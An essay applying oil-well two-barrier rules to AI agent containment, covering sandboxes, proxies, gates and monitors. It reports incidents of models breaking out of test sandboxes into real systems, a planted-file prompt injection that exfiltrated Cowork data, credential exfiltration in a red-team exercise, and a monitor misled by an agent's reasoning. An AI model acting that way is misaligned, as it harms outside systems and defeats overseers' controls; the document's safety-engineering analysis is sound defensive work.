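# Independent, Verified Barriers for Containing AI Agents

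## Oil wells, AI agents and the two-barrier rule

The two-barrier rule is a safety requirement in oil and gas engineering. Wherever a well could release its contents to the outside, the operator must have two barriers between the pressurised rock and the surface, each able to stop the flow by itself. Norway's industry standard for well integrity, NORSOK D-010, includes this rule. The standard also requires operators to keep the barriers independent of each other, test them against written criteria and know their condition.

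Companies that run AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on computers or the world, and some of the actions those tools allow are harmful. Companies need barriers between the agent and the systems it could damage. They have to decide how many barriers to use, what counts as one, and what evidence shows that it works. Oil-well engineers had written answers to these questions more than twenty years ago.

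### How a well blows out

A reservoir is permeable rock that holds oil, gas or water under pressure. When a drill bit opens a hole into it, the fluid has a path to the surface, and what keeps it in place during drilling is mostly another liquid. The crew fills the hole with drilling fluid, or "mud", a dense mixture that they pump down through the drill pipe and that returns up the space around it. A standing column of liquid presses on the bottom of the hole with a pressure

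$$p = \rho g h$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the liquid, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $h$ the vertical height of the column. As long as $p$ exceeds the pressure in the pores of the rock, nothing flows in.

The mud's pressure can be only slightly higher than the reservoir's. Suppose the reservoir lies 3,000 metres down at a pressure of 36 megapascals, and the mud has a density of 1,300 kilograms per cubic metre. The column of mud then exerts about 38.3 megapascals at that depth, roughly six per cent more than the reservoir pressure. If mud drains into a crack in the rock and its level in the hole falls by 200 metres, the pressure drops to about 35.7 megapascals and reservoir fluid starts to flow into the well. Much heavier mud would increase the margin, but too much pressure would fracture the rock and mud would drain into the fractures.

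Engineers call an unintended inflow a kick. A gas kick tends to get worse if nobody acts. The gas rises, expands as the pressure on it falls, and pushes mud out of the top of the well, which lightens the column and lets in more gas. This process can end in a blowout, which is an uncontrolled flow. To prevent one, the crew watches for early signs of a kick, such as more mud coming back than went down, and then closes the blowout preventer, a stack of very large valves at the top of the well. Some of these close around the drill pipe, while the shear ram cuts through the pipe and seals the hole. With the well shut, the crew can pump in heavier mud until the pressure of the column exceeds that of the reservoir again.

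A closed blowout preventer is of little use if gas can get round it. The pressure underneath also pushes on the steel casing that lines the hole, the cement between casing and rock, and the wellhead that ties these together. Standards Norway's *Well integrity in drilling and well operations* (2004), the third revision of D-010, reflects this in its example drawing for ordinary drilling, which groups six parts into two barriers. The primary barrier is the fluid column. The secondary barrier consists of the casing cement, casing, wellhead, blowout preventer and, where the rig has one, a high-pressure riser (the pipe from the wellhead up to the rig).

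### What the rule requires

The 2004 text requires operators to have "two well barriers available during all well activities and operations" where a pressure difference could drive an uncontrolled flow out of the well to the external environment. This also applies to suspended and abandoned wells. One barrier is enough where the fluid could only flow from one underground zone to another. The second barrier can be "available" without being closed. During normal drilling, the blowout preventer stays open because the pipe has to pass through it, and the crew can close it when the first barrier fails.

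For independence, the primary and secondary barriers must "to the extent possible" have no elements in common, and no single failure may lead to an uncontrolled outflow. If they share an element, the operator must analyse the risk and reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, says that for barriers in general, a single fault or incident should not be able to impair several important ones at once.

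Verification means showing, by test, inspection or proof, that a barrier meets its acceptance criteria, which are the written technical and operational requirements for relying on it. The crew verifies a new well barrier by applying a pressure difference and checking for leaks, operating any part that has to move, or using another specified method. The acceptable leak rate is zero unless the criteria specify another figure. The operator must then monitor barrier status (intact, weakened or lost) "at all times when such monitoring is possible".

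Two of these four requirements, independence and known status, apply only as far as possible, but the number of barriers is fixed. That seems sensible, since some sharing is hard to avoid (both barriers in a well may depend on the same length of casing), but it means the phrase "two independent barriers" is somewhat stronger than the actual rule.

### From 1997 to the 2026 draft

The standard grew out of a change in Norwegian regulation. Løkke-Sørensen's *D-010* recounts that in 1992 the regulator moved from prescribing methods, such as surveying the hole every 100 metres, to prescribing outcomes, such as knowing where the hole is at all times. A year later the industry began the NORSOK programme to cut costs through common standards, and the programme produced the first edition of this one, Standards Norway's *NORSOK D-010:1997* (1997). The 2004 revision reorganised the whole text around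 well integrity and added a library of 50 barrier elements with their acceptance criteria, along with drawings showing which elements make up each barrier, many of them from the oil company Norsk Hydro.

Løkke-Sørensen led the 16 experts who rewrote the standard in response to the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. They worked through more than 2,300 submissions from 35 companies. Their edition of June 2013 had nine more barrier elements, fuller requirements for plugging and abandoning wells, and a new requirement that wells be designed so that the operator could bring a blowout under control by drilling one relief well. Some designs would have needed two or three.

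The fifth edition, published in 2021, kept the core of the rule. SPE's *Updated NORSOK Standard D-010* (2021), the slides of a Society of Petroleum Engineers seminar on the new edition, still describes the two barriers as independent envelopes that may share elements. The additions include a table of the minimum number of barriers and conditions under which a crew may test the blowout preventer every three weeks instead of every two. *Qualification of the Cementitious Material Rock-based Geopolymer in Permanent Plug & Abandonment* (Kvamen, 2022), a master's thesis that quotes the 2021 text at length, gives more detail. The clause on single failures now covers the well's whole life cycle. The minimum length of a high-pressure leak test was ten minutes in 2004 and is thirty in Kvamen's summary. The standard form for describing a barrier element has a row, absent from the 2004 form, for extra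 criteria when the element belongs to both barriers.

A correction came out in 2024, and the consolidated text is Standards Norway's *NORSOK D-010:2021+AC:2024* (2024). A 2026 draft of the next edition was open for comment until 21 May, according to Standards Norway's *Two NORSOK D standards are revised and on public enquiry*. The draft's main changes concern plugging, managed pressure drilling, well intervention and documentation.

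### AI agents and the usual protections

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Software around it runs any command in that text and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop continues until the task ends or someone stops it. What the agent can do therefore depends heavily on what that software connects it to. An affordance is an action that an agent's tools, permissions and connections make possible. For example, a model with a search tool can read web pages, and if it also has a shell (a command line on a real machine) and an administrator's password, it can delete a company's records.

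Developers and their customers use a fairly standard set of protections:

- A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which the agent's code runs.
- Egress control is a rule, enforced outside the agent, on which network connections may leave the sandbox.
- Credential limits keep passwords and access keys that the task does not need out of the agent's reach.
- An action gate checks each proposed action before it runs, and allows it, blocks it or escalates it.
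- A monitor watches the agent's actions, network traffic or stated reasoning, and raises an alarm or stops the run.
- Human approval makes certain actions wait until a person agrees to them.
- Model training makes the agent less likely to attempt harmful actions at all.

Training shapes what an agent tends to do. The rest belong to containment, which means limiting what it is able to do.

In practice these barriers overlap. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and that for some tasks it also disables their internet access, so the sandbox and egress control are combined. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, by default, tests of a model's hacking skills should run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the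 model, with the access keys kept elsewhere. Anthropic has also built a classifier, an automated system that sorts behaviour into categories, to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. These responses could be listed as an action gate, a monitor and a call for human help, but all three depend on the same classifier detecting the attempt.

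### Defence in depth, and what the well rule adds

Defence in depth means combining several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause the harm. The familiar illustration is the Swiss cheese model, which goes back to the psychologist James Reason. Each layer is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The model helps counter the tendency to blame whoever made the last mistake. But it is very permissive, because anything that sometimes helps counts as a slice, and it includes no rule for how many slices are enough.

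The well rule is stricter than defence in depth, partly because it sets a minimum number of barriers and defence in depth does not. An operator with only one working barrier where the rule requires two is out of compliance, however many other precautions are in place, and has to restore the second before carrying on.

The two-barrier rule depends on what counts as a barrier. A barrier is a complete closed boundary, made of one or more elements, that by itself stops the unwanted flow or effect. Casing, cement and a blowout preventer would be three slices in the Swiss cheese model, but a well engineer counts them together as parts of one barrier because none of them can hold back a reservoir alone. This strict definition may exclude useful safeguards for AI agents. A filter that catches nine in ten harmful actions is a good slice, but it is doubtful that it counts as a barrier.

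A barrier also has to pass a test before anyone relies on it. People draw the slices in a Swiss cheese diagram from a list of the safeguards a system is supposed to have, but a well crew has to put pressure on the barrier and record the result.

AI developers faced this problem in practice in the summer of 2026. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI's models had bypassed the controls separating them from the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described a new design for its own research systems with "multiple independent layers of controls". High-risk workloads get two separate layers of network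 isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computing cluster, so that if one fails, the other should still block access to the internet. This is close to the single-failure clause in D-010.

Anthropic says it had lacked explicit boundaries in the prompt, a process for verifying that the sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene in real time. These all look worth having, but a well engineer would not count them as three more barriers. A boundary in the prompt is an instruction, so it depends on the agent following it. Verification checks a barrier but does not add one. The monitor could count as a barrier if it can stop a harmful action before the harm occurs.

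### The database agent

Such counting is easier to check with a hypothetical example. A company keeps its customers' accounts and orders in the live database behind its website. An AI agent maintains the database by applying updates, repairing slow queries, adding storage and clearing out old records, mostly at night. It has a shell, credentials for the company's cloud account and write access to the database. The company wants to prevent the loss or corruption of live records, the copying of customer data outside the company, and changes to other systems that the cloud credentials also give access to.

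The company has taken several precautions. The agent runs in a sandbox, and its outgoing connections pass through a proxy, an intermediary server with a list of approved destinations. An action gate holds any command it recognises as a deletion until an engineer approves it. A monitor reads the agent's commands and can end the run, and the model's developer has trained it to avoid destructive actions. The proxy, the gate and the monitor all run in the same cloud account, and the agent holds credentials for that account.

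## What counts as a barrier

A company that wants two barriers around its database agent first needs a rule for counting them. Standards Norway defines a well barrier as an "envelope of one or several dependent barrier elements" that prevents fluid from flowing unintentionally out of the rock into another formation or to the surface. It defines a barrier element as a part that cannot stop the flow by itself. The elements are dependent because a leak in any one of them opens the envelope.

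These definitions are slightly inconsistent. A barrier can be a single element, such as the fluid column during drilling, but an element is defined as unable to stop the flow alone. Judging by the definitions quoted in *Defining a two-barrier philosophy* (Fjågesund, 2019), the 2013 edition kept this inconsistency. It matters little in practice because the two-barrier rule counts envelopes, not elements.

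### Why five parts make one barrier

Suppose the mud has failed to hold back the reservoir and the crew has closed the shear ram. The gas underneath has several possible ways out, and each part of the secondary barrier closes one of them:

- The blowout preventer closes the hole itself, including the bore of the drill pipe that the ram has cut.
- The casing stops gas from leaving the hole sideways and escaping through shallower rock.
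- The casing cement fills the gap between steel and rock, where gas could otherwise climb up the outside of the casing.
- The wellhead seals the joint between the casing and the equipment above it.
- The high-pressure riser, on rigs that have one, contains the gas between the wellhead and a blowout preventer up on the rig.

None of these parts can stand in for another. If the cement has a channel in it, gas goes up the outside of the casing and a perfect blowout preventer makes no difference. Each extra part an envelope needs is one more way for it to fail. To take invented figures, if each of the five parts has a 1% chance of failing when the crew needs it, and the failures are independent, the chance that the barrier fails is

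$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^5 \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. Someone who mistook the parts for five barriers, each able to stop the flow by itself, would calculate $0.01^5$, which is one in ten billion.

The list of parts has grown since 2004. SPE names criteria for "in-situ formation" among the additions in the 2021 edition, whose drilling drawing shows the rock as a sixth part of the secondary barrier. This makes sense because cement can only seal against sound rock.

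Fjågesund describes the arrangement as "hat-over-hat", with one complete cover on top of another. Engineers also count barriers by route (inside the drill pipe, inside the casing, outside the casing) or number the stages of a response as primary, secondary and tertiary. During a kick, the crew may have several options, such as circulating the gas out, and each could count as a separate barrier. Fjågesund prefers one clearly defined secondary envelope, drawn in its final state with the blowout preventer closed. That way, everyone on the rig counts the same two barriers.

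A drawing is also valid for only one state of the well. On a floating rig, the mud column continues above the seabed through the riser and adds to the pressure at the bottom. If the riser comes off, seawater replaces that mud. Suppose the well from the earlier example, with 38.3 megapascals of mud pressure against a reservoir at 36, is in 1,000 metres of water. Seawater weighs about 275 kilograms per cubic metre less than this mud, so disconnecting the riser lowers the pressure by 2.7 megapascals to 35.6, and the well can flow.

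For this reason Standards Norway does not accept the fluid column as a barrier once the riser is off. Where the remaining pressure might be too low, the operator has to compensate, preferably by making an inflow less likely (with heavier mud, for example). Otherwise, the operator can strengthen the remaining barrier with a plug below the wellhead or a second shear ram.

### When one barrier is enough

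One barrier is required where fluid could flow only between underground zones, and two where it could reach the outside. This is probably because a flow between zones can damage a reservoir but does not put gas on a rig floor or oil in the sea.

The standard makes an exception for the top of the hole, which a crew may drill with the fluid column as its only barrier because there is no surface casing yet to carry a blowout preventer. The crew should avoid zones that might hold shallow gas, which would test that single barrier, and it must install the blowout preventer before drilling out below the surface casing.

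A similar rule for AI agents could read as follows. This is a proposal and not an existing requirement.

One barrier is enough if an unauthorised effect would stay inside systems that the company controls and the company has shown that it can reverse the effect; otherwise, two barriers are necessary.

If the database agent wrongly removes an index (a lookup structure that speeds up queries), an engineer can rebuild it, so one barrier is enough. Copying customer data out of the company always requires two, because nobody can recall a copy. For deleting live orders, the number depends on the backup. If the company has practised restoring orders from a backup the agent can't access, the deletion is reversible and one barrier is arguably enough. If the agent's credentials also cover the backup, the company needs two.

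The well rule classifies flows only by where they end up, not by whether they can be reversed. Fluid that has crossed between two zones does not flow back by itself. But keeping effects "inside" is less reassuring in software, because a company could lose most of its business without any effect leaving its own database.

*How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering article from Anthropic, uses similar reasoning under the name "blast radius", the damage that a failure could do. For example, an agent that can only read a database is suitable for much wider use than one that writes to the live system. Anthropic judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high for release in April 2026.

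### The database agent's two envelopes

Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, points out in *Agent Safety is a Box* that a model's reasoning does nothing by itself and that agents achieve their goals through side effects, such as a changed file, a call to a cloud service or a payment. For an agent, then, "flow" can mean an unauthorised effect on a named system outside the sandbox.

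The word "unauthorised" is necessary because the database agent has to change the database to do its job. Similarly, a production well exists to let oil out, so the definition of a well barrier covers only unintentional flow. The system needs a name because a boundary closed to one effect may be open to another. For example, the company's action gate holds deletions for approval but does nothing about copying. Each kind of harm therefore needs its own drawing.

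A sandbox, a proxy and withheld credentials can together stop an agent from copying customer data to a computer outside the company. They count as one barrier rather than three because each depends on the others. Without the sandbox, the agent's traffic can bypass the proxy. With a sandbox but no proxy, the company can only cut the agent off completely or leave its connections open. And if the agent holds powerful cloud credentials, it can change the proxy's settings or have the cloud provider copy the data without any traffic leaving the sandbox.

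Brooker recommends a design with the same structure. The agent runs in an isolated environment with a single opening, a gateway that controls which tools the agent can use and applies fixed rules to each call. One example is a rule that allows refunds only below $500. The agent cannot go round the gateway because the environment blocks all other network traffic. Brooker calls the whole arrangement a "box", in the singular, which is how a well engineer would count it. (Amazon sells the components, so this is not a disinterested recommendation, but the argument does not depend on whose components they are.)

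For a second barrier, the company could put another boundary around the whole part of its cloud that holds the sandbox and the database, and manage it from a separate account. In the style of the well standard, the drawing would look like this:

| Barrier | Element | Route it closes | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Sandbox | Connections that go round the proxy | In place |
| Primary | Proxy | Connections to destinations, or to accounts at those destinations, that the company has not approved | Checks destinations only |
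| Primary | Withheld cloud credentials | Copying inside the cloud account; changes to the proxy's rules | Missing, since the agent holds the credentials |
| Secondary | Outer network boundary | Traffic to unapproved places from anywhere around the database | Missing |
| Secondary | Ban on sharing data with outside accounts | Copies made with the cloud provider's own tools | Missing |

The company has a sandbox, a proxy, an action gate, a monitor and a trained model, but no complete barrier against this flow. The easiest improvement is probably to replace the agent's cloud credentials with a narrower set that covers only its maintenance work.

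A drawing like this covers only the routes that someone has listed. Most of the routes in a well are clear from its geometry, but in a cloud account somebody has to know every service that can move data, and the table will omit any route that nobody thought of.

### How Anthropic contains three products

Anthropic uses a different design for each of its three main agent products. In claude.ai, the chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container, a lightweight isolated environment whose files disappear after the session. The agent has no access to the user's computer, so it can do little damage, but the range of work it can do is also limited.

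Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the user's own machine. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each request as requests increased. It then added a sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks the network by default, which reduced requests by 84%. But a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, and a careless approval or persuasive planted text can get a command run outside it.

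The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show how many of the harmful requests people approved. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests. The drop in attention is more worrying.

Claude Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic did not want to rely on users to judge commands they could not understand. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. On the real machine, the agent could see only a settings folder and the folder the user had chosen. Passwords and keys stayed outside the virtual machine. No process could grant an exception to these limits.

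Anthropic later moved the software loop that runs the agent out of the virtual machine, because the whole product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The code that the agent writes still runs inside. Anthropic also moved out the local connectors, the programs that link Claude to other software on the computer, and administrators decide which ones to allow. Each connector gives the agent a route around the virtual machine, so it needs some other control.

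Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two work from outside its operating system and would keep working if the agent gained full control inside. The other four are enforced from within, and Anthropic deliberately kept them minimal. Someone assessing the barrier against an agent that has taken over the virtual machine could rely only on the two outer mechanisms, and would still need to check whether either closes the boundary alone.

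An outside researcher then found a way to get data out of Cowork. Every control worked as designed, and Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Cowork's proxy had to allow traffic to Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models, because the product cannot work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its approved list.

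In well terms, each element met its specification, but the envelope was never closed against this flow. The proxy controlled which company received the data but not whose account, and the harm depended on the account. Anthropic now treats each entry on an approved list as permission for everything the agent could do at that destination. It also added another proxy that passes requests to the API only if they carry the session's own token. This proxy sits inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from others. That is a good reason, but a control inside the virtual machine is generally more exposed to the code running there than one outside.

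The standard components Anthropic used, such as the virtual machine software, held up in all of these products. The component that failed was a proxy Anthropic had built itself. This is consistent with an envelope being no better than its weakest part.

Few outsiders could have drawn these boundaries before Anthropic described them. The programmer Simon Willison had often complained that sandbox products lack thorough documentation. In a note on Anthropic's article, he wrote that it is hard to know how much to trust these products without it (Willison 2026, *How we contain Claude across products*).

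### Prompts, training, approvers, logs and off switches

Many of the protections that AI companies call guardrails would not appear in such a drawing. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the usual stack as including input filters, output checks and continuous attempts to break the system. These guardrails "detect and mitigate, but rarely guarantee safety", and most lack any proof of what they cover. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), on the concepts and methods behind AI guardrails, suggests that the idea of a guardrail may be too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk.

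Norway's offshore regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), had a similar problem with the word "barrier". Its *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017) criticises the widespread view that anything helpful is a barrier. On that view, nobody can write requirements that an inspector could check. PSA separates barriers from "safe and robust solutions", which make dangerous situations less likely. Its own idea of a barrier is wider than the well standard's and includes measures that limit damage, such as evacuation. An evacuation saves lives but leaves the well open, so it would not count towards the two envelopes.

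A layer of protection around an agent can therefore close all or part of a boundary, lower the chance of a demand (an event that the boundary has to stop), or limit the damage after the boundary has failed.

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. Including "Never delete live records" is sensible and should reduce attempts to delete them, but like any instruction, it can't block a deletion. The nearest equivalent on a rig is a written procedure. PSA says a procedure is not a barrier element in itself, though it may be useful to the people who operate the barrier.

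Safety training is hard to classify. Anthropic groups it with system prompts, among the measures that shape an agent's tendencies. But one could argue that training should count as a barrier because it works much like drilling mud, the primary barrier in drilling. Mud keeps gas in the reservoir by removing the pressure difference that would push it out, rather than by walling the reservoir off. Training is similarly meant to remove the agent's drive towards harmful actions.

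A drilling crew can measure the density and height of its mud column and has an estimate of the pressure in the rock, so it can calculate the margin between the mud's pressure and the rock's. Nobody has a comparable figure for a model. In one test of resistance to planted instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, so the success rate depends heavily on how persistent the attacker is.

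How well training works also depends on where the harmful instruction comes from. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent secret credentials out of the company. The request came from a legitimate user and looked routine, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment, on outgoing traffic and on which files the agent could read, could have stopped it. Training clearly lowers the chance that a barrier will be needed, perhaps by a great deal, but on present evidence it should not be drawn as a barrier itself.

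A human approver can be part of a barrier. PSA treats people with defined roles as barrier elements, along with the actions they have to carry out, and says companies have paid too little attention to them. In one of its examples, a control-room operator opens the valves that relieve pressure after a gas leak. The operator, the action and the valves together perform the function. Fjågesund gives people less weight. It describes well integrity figuratively as 90% technical, and calls the organisational and operational remainder "weak" but necessary to make the rest run smoothly. PSA still normally prefers passive barriers to ones that need activating, and automatic activation to manual.

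The engineer who approves the database agent's deletions is a barrier element only in combination with the gate. The gate has to hold every deletion for approval, including those written in an unfamiliar way, and the agent must have no other route to the records. The engineer has to understand the command and be free to refuse it. Someone who is woken at three in the morning and approves a long database script in four seconds does not meet that condition. PSA would also expect checkable requirements, such as specific competence and a response time.

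A log that someone reads the next day cannot stop the action it records. It may limit the damage if it helps engineers identify which records to restore, or lets them cancel a stolen key before anyone uses it. But it may not help even with this when the harm looks like normal work. Anthropic notes that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

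An off switch resembles a blowout preventer, which also stays open until somebody needs it. The blowout preventer counts as a barrier because a kick usually gives some warning, and a trained crew can shut the well before the gas reaches the surface. An agent can delete a table in under a second, so a person will nearly always use the switch too late to do more than limit the damage. Copying a very large database might take hours, so a reliable alarm connected to an automatic switch could form part of a barrier against it, provided that the switch acts before the first customer's record has left. When the switch stops the agent, the company would also have to revoke the agent's credentials and cancel any jobs it has scheduled in the cloud account, because those jobs will run even without the agent.

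## What makes two barriers independent

The database agent's second envelope is worth building only if it would still hold after the first one failed. Standards Norway's rule is that the two barriers have no common elements "to the extent possible" and that no single failure leads to an outflow. A common element belongs to both barriers, so its failure damages both.

An engineer can look for parts that two barriers share by comparing their parts lists. It is harder to rule out a single failure that would defeat both, because one event can do that even when the barriers share no parts.

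The standard allows two barriers to share some elements. The illustration that opens its list of definitions shows a crew working in a finished well through coiled tubing, a long, thin pipe that unwinds from a reel. Both barriers in the illustration rely on three common elements: the body of the valve package under the riser, the production tree at the top of the well, and one of the tree's valves.

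Casing is probably the hardest part for the two barriers to avoid sharing. The 2004 drawing for ordinary drilling lists it only under the secondary barrier, but it also holds the mud column, which is the primary barrier. A casing leak breaches the secondary barrier and can also shorten the mud column by letting mud drain into the rock outside.

### The loss of control at Gullfaks C

Statoil, the Norwegian oil company now called Equinor, lost control of a well on its Gullfaks C platform in the North Sea on 19 May 2010. The Norwegian research institute IRIS (2011) reconstructed the events, mostly from Statoil's internal documents, in a study that Statoil commissioned on the regulator's orders.

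Statoil was drilling a new branch from a 1991 well. In spring 2009 it had found pressure between two of the old casings, a sign of weakened barriers, and it removed the upper part of the inner casing. This seems to have left the surrounding casing, 13⅜ inches in diameter, as the wall of the upper hole.

The pressure margin was also narrow. Meland, in *Code red*, attributes this to decades of production, which had lowered the pressure in the main reservoir and made the rock easier to fracture, while a layer above it still held high pressure. After a kick in December 2009 and months of further trouble, Statoil switched to managed pressure drilling. In this method the crew uses lighter mud and makes up the difference by applying pressure at the surface, so that the pressure at the bottom is

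$$p = \rho g h + p_s$$

where $p_s$ is the applied pressure. In the well from the earlier example, with its reservoir at 36 megapascals, mud of 1,200 kilograms per cubic metre would exert only 35.3. Another 1.5 megapascals at the surface would bring the total to 36.8 and hold the gas back. The crew can adjust $p_s$ much faster than it can change the mud. But it can only apply pressure to a closed system, and the casing is part of that system, so the casing now belongs to the primary barrier as well as the secondary.

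The crew at Gullfaks C had reached 4,800 metres and was cleaning out the well when the 13⅜-inch casing failed. Moritis (2010) reports in *Statoil completes report on Gullfaks C incident* that a leak in the casing had grown into a hole. Mud escaped into the rock, the applied pressure disappeared and gas flowed into the well. The crew shut the well, but gas reached the platform several times that day. Meland reports that 89 people left and 140 stayed to regain control.

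Shutting a well puts gas pressure on the casing, and this casing had a hole in it. IRIS traced the escaping fluid through the hole and the cement outside the casing to the foot of the next casing, where the rock had failed under the pressure. It concluded that the casing that failed was part of both barriers.

Solids and cuttings then happened to pack the well and limit the inflow. BBC's *'Chance' saved Norway's Statoil well from blast* quotes the regulator's view that "only chance" had averted an underground blowout or an explosion. Statoil considered the risk of a major accident relatively low, but the regulator's judgement seems more reasonable, given how much depended on an unplanned blockage. The company spent two months restoring what Statoil's *Gullfaks incident entails drill routine changes* (2010) calls "barrier no. 2". Statoil estimated the lost or delayed production at 1,084 million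 kroner and its other losses at 677 million.

The well standard would have allowed Statoil to share the casing between the two barriers, but only if it analysed the risk properly and took measures to compensate. IRIS found important gaps in the risk assessment for managed pressure drilling, and its interviews indicated that Statoil had not revised the drilling plan when it changed the method. Statoil (2010) accepted that its own investigators and the regulator's had both found serious deficiencies in the planning.

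Watching the shared casing closely would have been an obvious way to compensate. The pressure outside it rose for weeks before the incident, but the drilling team did not notice. According to Meland, production staff had measured the pressure around the well but did not pass the measurements on to the drillers.

Offshore Energy's *Norway* reports that the regulator thought Statoil could probably have avoided the incident by learning from earlier mistakes and using expertise it already had. The company was later fined 30 million kroner, according to News in English's *Statoil fined over platform negligence*. After Statoil lost control of another well in 2016, the Petroleum Safety Authority found faults, including in well barrier design, that largely matched those from Gullfaks C.

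### Shared parts

Barriers can also share parts that are less visible than a casing. Hauge, Kråkenes and colleagues (2011) point out in *Barriers to prevent and limit acute releases to sea* that production systems on a platform traditionally keep safety equipment separate from operating equipment, but drilling systems often do not. Their example is mud control, which the crew needs both for ordinary drilling and for bringing a kick under control, so a breakdown could cause the emergency and also take away part of the response.

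This kind of sharing is easy to miss in software. A company might buy an action gate and a monitor from different suppliers and find that both check users' identities through the same login service. If that service fails or someone gains control of it, both products are affected. OpenAI's evaluations also had a shared service for installing software packages.

Comparing two barriers' lists of elements will miss a shared part if the lists aren't detailed enough to include it. For the database agent, "proxy", "gate" and "monitor" look like separate entries until someone adds the cloud account in which all three run.

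### Shared causes and the limits of adding more training

Two barriers with no common part can still fail from the same cause. A crew might set two cement plugs at different depths in a well but mix both from the same bad batch. Similarly, one administrator may misunderstand a network rule and make the same mistake in two places.

Barriers can also fail together because they share a supplier. In its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic reports that one outside partner had built all the test environments involved. The incidents spanned four models and seven runs. In each case, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Using several environments gives little protection if one supplier makes the same kind of mistake in all of them.

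The base model may be the most important shared cause of failure, since a company can easily use the same model, or close relatives of it, as the agent, the monitor and the reviewer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the related problem of whether different methods of making models safe would fail under the same conditions.

The comparison covers seven techniques. Three train a model on feedback from different sources: human raters, another AI that applies written principles, or a supervisor weaker than the model (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering alters the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the combined results. Scientist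 AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether each of seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of failure. Their summary table gives these answers:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail under it |
|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost in money or performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
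| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
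| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The three feedback methods are also the cheapest, and they may fail under almost all the same conditions. By these judgements, adding AI feedback to human feedback protects against none of the conditions under which human feedback may fail. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, the last in the table, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

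This analysis is theoretical, with no experiments, and its authors call it exploratory. It is also inconsistent about iterated amplification: the text allows for deception and collusion, but the table rules both out. Two techniques with the same weakness may not fail on the same occasion, and estimating how often they would requires a measure of correlation, which the table's yes-or-no answers don't provide. The analysis leaves out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, so a company can't use it to determine whether its sandbox and its model's training would fail together. It does give a reason to doubt that several kinds of safety training provide several independent protections.

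### Shared information

Engineers choose the mud's density from an estimate of the pressure in the rock. If they also use that estimate to decide how strong the casing must be, an error in it can weaken both barriers. The kick at Gullfaks C in December 2009 happened because the pressure was higher than expected. Later seismic studies showed that a layer of limestone, which had sealed in the high pressure below, was cracked where the crew had drilled. Statoil's investigators recommended updating the pressure forecasts.

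A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning has a similar weakness, because the agent writes the information the monitor uses to judge it. Anthropic tested several monitors on the recorded incidents. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

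Anthropic's new offline monitors, which review a run afterwards and read the model's reasoning, would have caught the other incidents but missed this one. The reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated and so conclude that no real harm was occurring. An offline monitor acts too late to be a barrier, but a live monitor or a human approver who relied on the same reasoning could make the same mistake and let a harmful action through.

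Another Anthropic experiment helps to separate the effect of sharing information from the effect of sharing a model. The researchers showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool result that the agent, also Mythos 5, had received during the incident, but without the preceding context. These instances were much more likely than the agent to read the results as signs of a real system. Since the model was the same, the accumulated context seems to have caused much of the agent's misreading. A company that has to use one model as both agent and monitor may still gain something by keeping the agent's reasoning from the monitor.

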